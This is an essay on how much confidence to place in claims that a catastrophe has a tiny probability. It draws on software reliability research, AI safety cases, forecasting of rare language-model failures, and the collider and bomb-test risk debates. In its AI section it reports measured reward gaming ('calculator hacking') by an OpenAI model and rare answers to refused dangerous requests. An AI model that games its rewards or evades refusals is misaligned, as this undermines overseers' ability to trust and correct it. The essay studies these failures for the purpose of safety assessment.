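Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors have faced this problem for decades. The usual aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is not excessive, because each aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically and fleets fly for many hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a single system which just meets the target would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

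The difficulty is in finding out whether a system meets the target. Suppose that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the tester knew nothing about its reliability beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance of its running for another *s* hours without failing is then

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To establish the same odds for a billion hours, a tester would need a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 114 years.

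Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, testers increased the total running time nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

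A tester who believes, after a 1,000-hour test, that a system will run for a million hours without failure must, in effect, have believed it before the test began. That belief often comes from the record of the method that produced the system. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula to assess such a record. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in 12.

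The same formula applies to arguments. It gives a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the figure Ord and colleagues gave the engineers, only after 998 similar reports that are all known to be sound, and no such record exists for reports on global catastrophes.

Having two teams write the program separately helps less than one might hope. In several experiments, the versions failed together more often than would be expected by chance. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, the other's is more likely to fail there too. Two independent arguments about a catastrophe could go wrong together for the same reason, even if the people who wrote them had never met.

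In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two engineers looked back and thought their message still held. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible. But once the tests are long enough, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and would detect a failure.

### What a doubted claim can support

In the early 1990s, the emergency shutdown software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show it met that limit. After reviewing the rest of the plant, including a simpler backup system, they found that a limit of one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulator accepted that.

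Some of the reasoning at the time went roughly like this: we are fairly confident of one in 10,000, so to be on the safe side we will claim one in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this is justified. An expert claims that the probability of failure is at most *p*, and has doubt *x* that the claim is true. The expert has nothing else to say. In the worst case that fits these statements, the probability is exactly *p* if the claim is true, and the system is certain to fail if it is false. The overall chance of failure is then at most

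(1 − *x*) × *p* + *x* = *p* + *x* − *px*

which is very nearly *p* + *x*. This is the formula for argument error with a fallback probability of one.

If an expert claims a failure probability of one in a million with 99% confidence, then the claimed probability *p* is 0.000001, the doubt *x* is 0.01, and their sum is 0.010001. The claim therefore supports a failure probability of only about one in 100, which is about 10,000 times higher than the one claimed. At Sizewell, an expert would have needed 99.91% confidence in a claim of one in 10,000 to support a figure of one in 1,000.

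Bishop and colleagues admit that this is too pessimistic to be much use by itself. A system that always fails would be found out the first time anyone used it, so even a short run without failures rules out the worst cases. Their method gives these results for the same claim of one in a million, held with 99% confidence:

| Uses without a failure | Failure probability the claim supports |
|---|---|
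| 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 400 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 100 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 730,000 |

A tester who started from ignorance would need about a million successful uses to reach a failure estimate of one in a million. The expert gets close to that estimate with 10,000, because the argument makes very low failure rates believable and the record limits how high the failure rate could be if the argument is wrong. This works only if the uses are typical and someone would notice any failure.

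This may not be possible for the engineers' machine described at the start. If the danger is in switching it on for the first time, there is no record to consult. If the danger comes with each use, a run of safe uses helps, but it comes too late for anyone who needs a one-in-a-billion assurance before the first use.

A second way to improve on *p* + *x* is to find evidence about the fallback probability. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. The numbers are invented, but Strigini says that expensive safety analyses are "so often wrong". He recommends backup claims of the form "even if my main argument fails, these other facts show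 that the risk is below one in 10,000". If the backup claim were certain, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. Regulators already like to see such material, though it would be unnecessary if the main argument were certain to be right.

The probability that an argument is wrong is still a guess. In a 2023 talk, Strigini urged engineers to study history to learn how much to doubt their claims, for each kind of system and claim, but hardly anyone has done this outside a few mature industries.

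### Safety cases for AI

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some industries have long relied on them, and AI developers and regulators are now considering them for the most capable models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much confidence a safety case for such a model would deserve.

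They took a small part of a template for arguing that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In this part, the developer claims that if the model made a new kind of attack possible, the company would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. For this to be true, monitoring must catch the attack within a day, staff must revise the safety case within five days, and the company must then shut off the model within one more. Each of these three claims depends on some evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is relevant. The assumption that the three claims together are enough brings the total to seven components.

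If the seven components are independent and all necessary, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% confident in the whole, the developer must be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the seven components are only a fragment of the case. Even 95% is a modest standard. By the *p* + *x* bound, a developer who claims a one-in-a-million chance of disaster with 95% confidence has supported only an upper limit of about one in 20 on that chance.

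Multiplying the confidence in each step of an argument can make a thorough safety case score worse than a sloppy one, because splitting the argument into more steps, each with a little doubt, always lowers the product. The components also share staff and budgets, so they aren't independent. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who invented the method, advise using such numbers mainly for less critical systems, where the numbers matter less, and using absolute values with caution.

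Barrett and colleagues also had a panel of language models judge eight possible flaws in the template. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of holding up. Nobody had yet tried to fix the flaws, so these figures aren't an error rate for real safety cases, but they do suggest that getting from a plausible outline to 99.3% takes a lot of work.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

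Unlike nuclear engineers, AI developers can run a model millions of times, but rare failures are still expensive to measure. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs. Failures at that rate would not be rare for a popular model. A system that answers a billion queries a day would show even a one-in-a-billion behaviour about once a day.

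Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that models' failures clustered on a few values. On a juggling problem, one model made 82% of its mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By sampling more heavily where failures were common and then correcting for the oversampling, they cut the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of up to 156. Because failures cluster this way, a test that happened to leave out 2/7 would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

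In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures that haven't happened yet. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have, say, a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it on another attempt. The researchers estimate this chance for each test query and keep the ten highest estimates. On a suitable scale, these lie close to a straight line when plotted against the number of queries, so the researchers extend the line to forecast the chance for the query most likely to be answered in a much larger set.

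Researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and germs, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation, but about one forecast in seven was off by more than a factor of ten. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those people will actually send. If they don't, the forecast may be wrong even if the test data fall on a perfectly straight line.

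In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared their forecasts with the replies users got. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

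The forecasts were wrong mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough, particularly the tools the AI model could use. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the model of the situation was wrong, so a larger sample would only have made the wrong answer more precise. The result is unusually useful because the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcome and published the error. A few dozen more exercises like it would give AI developers a measured record of how far off their estimates tend to be, which people who write catastrophe reports lack.

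Other methods can estimate the probability of rarer events by giving up some realism. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. They first find prompts that produce fairly long answers, then search similar prompts for ones that produce longer answers, and so on, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. This can take as few as 200 runs. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the probabilities change with the distribution chosen. Eshra and colleagues say their figures aren't estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

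Another approach is to train a second model to produce the rare failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of doing this, and none of the earlier training methods beat simply sampling until some real failures turn up and then training on those. Because that method needs real failures to train on, it is little help for a behaviour that has never turned up.

### Machine-checked proof

Testing software covers only the cases somebody tries, while a mathematical proof can cover them all. If a computer checks each step of the proof, the reasoning almost certainly contains no mistakes. Such proofs have traditionally been slow to write. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

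Machine checking nearly eliminates errors of calculation, but it doesn't ensure that the proof is about the right thing. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error as long as it does one thing at a time and its input is below a set size. That guarantee doesn't extend to larger inputs.

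Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a standard method for searching sorted lists, which remained in the Java programming language for nine years. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published a handwritten proof that his version of the method was correct, but his version had the same bug. The method finds the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the result. Bentley's proof was correct for mathematical whole numbers, which can be as large as needed. But in a very long list, the sum is too big for the computer to store as an ordinary whole number, and it comes out negative.

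Machine-checked systems can fail in the same way. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions that the proofs relied on, mostly about how the verified code would interact with the unverified software around it.

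Three systems are too few to estimate an error rate, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Even good figures would apply only to claims that people can state precisely, such as the absence of memory errors. A proof that an AI system will never help to cause a catastrophe would need a formal description of its users and everything they might do with its answers.

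## Bomb tests and particle colliders: case histories of reassuring estimates

A few times, physicists have had to decide whether one of their experiments might destroy the world. Each time they concluded that it wouldn't and wrote down why. Their arguments resemble the engineers' report more closely than retracted papers or spreadsheets do, and critics have since examined them in detail and found mistakes.

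### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists couldn't call it impossible, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, and they agreed that more experiments were needed. The first bomb went off in July 1945, years before anyone made the measurements.

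Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation the following year. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen heats the air with how fast hot air loses energy as X-rays, which escape because the air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if the heating outpaces the loss, and they found that the loss was always greater. The ratio of loss to heating, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs far larger than those then planned could reach the temperatures that worried them.

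Kent notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and that they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They gave no figure for the risk.

The usual figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such a number, and in 2000 he asked Bethe about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably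 said it, since he never corrected Buck's account. If so, Compton was prepared to accept a risk of about three in a million, which comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945.

Later evidence supported the 1946 calculation. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions, without telling the experimenters what the results were for. Nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and the others had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, without igniting the atmosphere.

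Wiescher and Langanke also point out a reaction that the 1946 report left out. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. This can't set fire to anything, but by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The three physicists reached the right conclusion about fire from an incomplete list of reactions.

### Castle Bravo

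On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had worked from an incomplete list of possible nuclear reactions and expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to feed the explosion and assumed lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7, producing tritium, a fusion fuel. Ord and colleagues say this neglected reaction supplied most of the energy. They call the error a failure of the model, since the designers understood the relevant theory, and stress that it happened in a hard science, in an experiment everyone knew to be dangerous.

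In both cases, able physicists overlooked something that a neutron could do, and it would have been hard to tell beforehand which omission would matter. But Bravo's designers had misjudged the size of an explosion, by a factor of two to four. They had not given a one-in-a-billion probability for anything. Their mistake is good evidence that careful models can leave out something important, though much weaker evidence about how likely a global catastrophe is when they do.

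### The cosmic-ray argument

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven sends gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring and smashes them together (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016). In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collider might produce "strangelets" (Eric Johnson, *The Black Hole Case*, 2009). Newspapers picked up the story, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety review.

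Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would contain a third kind, and some theorists think it could be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had turned the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues wrote at the director's request, lists four conditions for this to happen. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to be dangerous, the collider must be able to make them, and they must be negatively charged. The four physicists considered each condition unlikely. But calculations using the theory of quarks are difficult, so they also looked for evidence that depended less on that theory.

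The safety argument for RHIC drew on collisions that already happen on the Moon. Cosmic rays, which are fast-moving particles from space, include heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. About 60 billion times a second, iron nuclei hit other iron nuclei on its surface at energies similar to or higher than those in an older Brookhaven accelerator. That makes about 10²⁸ collisions in the Moon's lifetime, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions that RHIC was to produce in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

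Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a loophole in the argument that colliders must be safe because the Moon has survived cosmic rays. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris flies on at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet would probably break up before it came to rest. In a collider the two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive and possibly destroy the Earth.

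To close the loophole, Dar and colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. A slow strangelet made this way would come to rest in the gas between the stars, which would eventually form a new star. The strangelet would then consume the star and make it explode like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovas per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could not have raised this rate by more than half without anyone noticing. This limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision at RHIC. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is below 2 in a billion per year.

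Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound.

The bound also depends heavily on its assumptions. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN, would collide lead nuclei at much higher energies than RHIC. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin for those experiments was about 53,000 times smaller, which raises the bound to roughly one in 10,000 per year. They added that the margin improves by 11 orders of magnitude if collisions between iron nuclei are as good at making strangelets as collisions between lead nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues report that there is no bound if strangelets decay but live longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, because those made in space would disappear before they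 reached a star, while one made at RHIC might still do harm. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes, though none that weakened the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

### What the Moon's survival rules out

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as their bound allows, the expected number of catastrophes would reach one after 500 million years, and the chance of the Earth being destroyed by then would be about 63%.

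The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake about the Moon. Under one set of cautious assumptions, the risk over RHIC's lifetime could be about one in 10,000, which the review called "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent guessed at how this had happened. On those assumptions, the Moon has had about 10,000 times as much exposure to the danger as the Earth would get from RHIC. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. That seems very reassuring, but the number of strangelets is in the exponent, so the Moon's survival quickly becomes weaker evidence against a risk as that risk gets smaller.

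| Risk of catastrophe at RHIC | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose someone initially thought a one-in-10,000 risk was just as plausible as no risk. After taking the Moon's survival into account, they should still assign a 27% probability to there being a one-in-10,000 risk. That risk would mean 600,000 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion.

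After Kent's criticism, the four physicists removed the phrase, tightened their bounds by a factor of ten and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. But he understood that the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in 2003. Kent's own paper also contained an error, giving the group's most cautious bound as twice its real value. He corrected it in 2015 after Johnson asked about it.

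Jaffe and colleagues replied that they had never considered the Moon central to their case. They relied on physical theory, and wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". To escape the lunar bound, one has to suppose that strangelets form only at rest, and only in collisions between the heaviest nuclei at RHIC's energies or above. These assumptions don't make strangelets any more likely to form. The group also thought lower-energy machines, which had already been running, were more likely to make them. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that searches at two such machines, one at Brookhaven and one at CERN, found none.

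In terms of the formula for argument error, this is a reasonable claim that the fallback probability is low, because if the lunar argument fails, the theoretical argument remains. But the two are not fully independent. Kent noted that the bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions, so a surprise in the theory could undermine both.

The physicists and their critics also disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent compared the bound with British rules on nuclear waste, under which an annual risk above one in a million of killing about five people is unacceptable. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, 2 million times lower than the bound from supernovas.

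Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is below the natural risk from asteroids, which is about one in a billion per year. Kent objected that the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse the deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. The supernova bound, which is only an upper limit, doesn't quite pass the asteroid test either.

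### Evidence that only survivors can collect

Another fear was that a collision might disturb empty space. If the present vacuum is not the most stable possible, a violent enough event could start a bubble of a different vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated that cosmic rays had already produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose past could have affected us. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would add almost nothing to that total, so Jaffe and colleagues put the risk below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

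Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that this reasoning ignores survivorship bias. Even if such catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to check would find that their own region had always escaped. The Earth's long survival therefore can't show that the catastrophes are rare.

One solution is to look only at things whose destruction people would have survived. If another planet had become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, its gravity would still affect its neighbours, so we could detect it. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has met this fate, which is evidence of safety as long as its destruction wouldn't have led to ours. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach us at the moment we first saw it.

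For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated that such a late formation would be very surprising if catastrophes struck more often than about once in a billion years. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven review's figure that natural events are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause such a disaster, and concluded that the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² per year.

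Ord and colleagues treat this as proof that a pivotal safety argument was flawed, and note that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone corrected it. Their criticism is fair for vacuum decay but less fair for strangelets, because the argument from distant stars didn't depend on the Earth's survival.

Kent disputed this correction in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, arguing that the Earth's age is no evidence of how likely most of these catastrophes are. An asteroid can't hit a planet that hasn't formed yet. If planets face the same danger in each year of their existence, a planet that forms late is as likely as one that forms early to last long enough for observers to evolve. Catastrophes make late planets rarer only if they also stop planets from forming. A vacuum bubble would do that, so Kent's objection has less force in the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most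 needed their argument.

Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. Under the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, the factor is only 10, which would make the bound 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with 10⁻¹².

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The safety argument about black holes changed several times in a decade, as Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. In a 2003 report, CERN answered that tiny black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that theory predicts but nobody has observed in a black hole.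 In 2004 a respected pioneer of the theory questioned that prediction.

CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation alone. Johnson says that it stopped relying on Hawking radiation, which overstates the change, since the LHC Safety Assessment Group still expected black holes to evaporate before they reached the walls of the detector, according to its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). The group also drew on a long paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, in which each successive argument matters only if the earlier ones fail.

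The first layer is that the black holes would decay. Under quantum mechanics, anything decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law applies to a black hole made from ordinary particles. Its expected lifetime is around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. This reasoning doesn't depend on the details of Hawking's calculation.

The second layer covers the case where the black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have been making charged black holes for billions of years, and ordinary electrical forces would have stopped the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun. Both bodies still exist, so black holes made by a collider could be dangerous only if they lost their charge quickly without evaporating. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens.

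The third layer applies if it happens anyway. How fast a black hole would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to its familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the Sun will die before the black hole grows large enough to matter. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes in white dwarfs, which are small, very dense stars, and those black holes would have consumed the stars long ago. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies in every case. In one of the worst cases, with a single extra dimension, no white dwarf about as heavy as the Sun could have lasted more than a few thousand years, but astronomers see white dwarfs that are over a billion years old.

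The third layer avoids a weakness in the second, which relies on the survival of the Earth and Sun as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection applies to that evidence, because nobody would be here if either had been destroyed. People could live in a universe without white dwarfs, though, and would notice their absence.

Giddings and Mangano also used the worst value wherever they were unsure, assuming that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. This protects against errors in those values but not against leaving out a physical process, as the Castle Bravo estimate did. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued the same year that the danger could not be ruled out, and Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but not all.

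### How low the fallback probability must be

Ord and colleagues admired the layered argument but did not think it settled the matter. Giddings and Mangano had given no probability, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from what an acceptable risk would require. Suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be at most

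1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

The part of the risk that comes from a flawed argument can't exceed this total. Ord and colleagues allowed the safety case a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they thought generous after what had happened at RHIC. The fallback probability must then be at most

(1.5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 1.5 × 10⁻³

or 0.15%. They considered it overly bold to go below that without a substantive argument, and nobody had supplied one.

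A defender of the LHC could try to argue that the fallback probability is low enough. The LHC can make black holes only if gravity becomes strong at energies it can reach, which Giddings and Mangano say most physicists find somewhat unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that this has a 1% chance of being true, and that if it is true and the safety case is flawed, the chance of disaster is 10%. The fallback probability is then 0.1%, which is within the limit, and the expected death toll is 650.

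Whether that is good enough depends on the limit, which Ord and colleagues chose only as an example. Kent guessed that most people would not let a physics experiment go ahead if it were certain to kill more than about ten people. A limit of ten expected deaths lowers the highest acceptable fallback probability to about one in 65,000. The invented figures above are far higher, so someone would have to justify much lower ones.

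### The physicists' replies and Johnson's advice to courts

Physicists at CERN mostly declined to discuss the risk as a probability. John Ellis, who worked on the 2008 safety review, told *Physics World* that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument applies to every new speculation. He accepted that the public could expect CERN to show that the argument was valid. Jos Engelen, the laboratory's chief scientific officer, said that officials had instructions to call the probability zero instead of very small. He explained that quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability even to a pen falling through a table, which never happens. The public, he said, would misunderstand if told that the chance was "not identical to zero".

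Engelen was right that such chances deserve no attention, for the same reason the dropped pencil deserves none. But Johnson calls Engelen's argument a straw man, because the critics weren't worried about random quantum events. They had described a specific way a collider might make a black hole, which physicists themselves had published.

Mangano did give a number in a talk at Oxford, citing probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson explains in a footnote that this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. Like the figure of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the Moon, it is the probability of seeing the evidence we have if the danger is real, and it holds only if the calculation behind it is sound.

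Johnson mainly considers what a judge should do if somebody sues to stop an experiment. The judge can't check the physics, and the experts who can are often involved in the experiment. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group came from its own theory division. Johnson therefore advises judges to decide how far to trust a safety argument by asking who made it, whether their careers depended on the answer, and what their colleagues expected of them. Judges should also ask how many judgement calls the argument needed, because a short, simple argument leaves less room for bias than a long one.

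He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent". Writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that unlikely events need attention if their impact would be large enough.

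Such questions can help a judge estimate the chance of a flaw, and CERN's engineering record might too. A magnet for the LHC broke apart in a 2007 test because of a design error that four engineering reviews had missed. But neither helps a judge estimate the fallback probability, which mattered just as much in the calculation for the LHC. People with a stake in an experiment can still be right about it, and a judge who looked only at their motives might stop a harmless experiment as readily as a dangerous one.

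### What safe operation shows

RHIC began running in 2000 and the LHC in 2008, and neither has destroyed the Earth. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, for the same reason that the Moon's survival is. If a collider had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the Earth each year, the Earth would have about a 12% chance of surviving 20 years. With an annual risk of one in 10,000, that chance would be 99.8%. Safe running is therefore evidence against a one-in-ten risk, but it can't distinguish a one-in-10,000 risk, which would still be intolerable, from no risk at all.

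On Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, the Earth's survival may not be evidence against the risk having been high, because whatever the risk was, anyone checking the record would find that the Earth had survived.

A disaster might also take a long time to become visible. A strangelet could grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed. Giddings and Mangano calculated that, with two extra dimensions, a stable black hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the planet. They then ruled this case out using evidence from white dwarfs, and running colliders safely for a few decades does not strengthen that argument.

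Experiments can provide better evidence by testing individual steps that a disaster would require. If a search should find strangelets if they exist but finds none, disaster becomes less likely. Survivorship bias doesn't affect such a search if it could also have detected harmless, positively charged strangelets, because the researchers would have survived to report them.

### What a case history can prove

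People remember Castle Bravo, like the Space Shuttle, because the prediction failed, so we can't use either case to estimate how often such predictions fail. The selection bias is reversed for catastrophes that would kill everyone, because anyone alive to study past experiments will find only those that didn't cause one.

A single case can still prove that this kind of error is possible. Experts overlooked an important reaction before the Bravo test, even though lives were at stake. Good physicists misread their own bounds in the collider papers, and a critic's correction also needed correcting.

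The cases also offer a little evidence about the fallback probability. The arguments about the atmosphere and the colliders had about half a dozen flaws or gaps: the missing carbon-14 reaction, the loophole in the lunar argument, the "comfortable" margin, the 1999 statement about black holes, the neglect of survivorship bias, and the faulty repair. As far as anyone can tell, none hid a real danger. That is encouraging, but even if one flaw in ten led to catastrophe, the chance of getting through six unharmed would be 53%. Supporting the 0.15% that the LHC calculation requires would take about 2,000 flawed arguments without a catastrophe, even ignoring survivorship bias.

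Ord and colleagues suggest a more practical check. If the method behind an estimate also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happened. Bomb designers would have to list the predicted and measured yields of every test, including forgotten ones.

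## Experiments on how people treat tiny probabilities

Few people work through a formula before they dismiss the stranger's offer or the disaster the engineers put at one in a billion. They may sense that such numbers are unreliable, in which case their intuition is a rough version of the reasoning about argument error. Or such a small number may mean nothing to them, and they would ignore it however good the argument behind it was.

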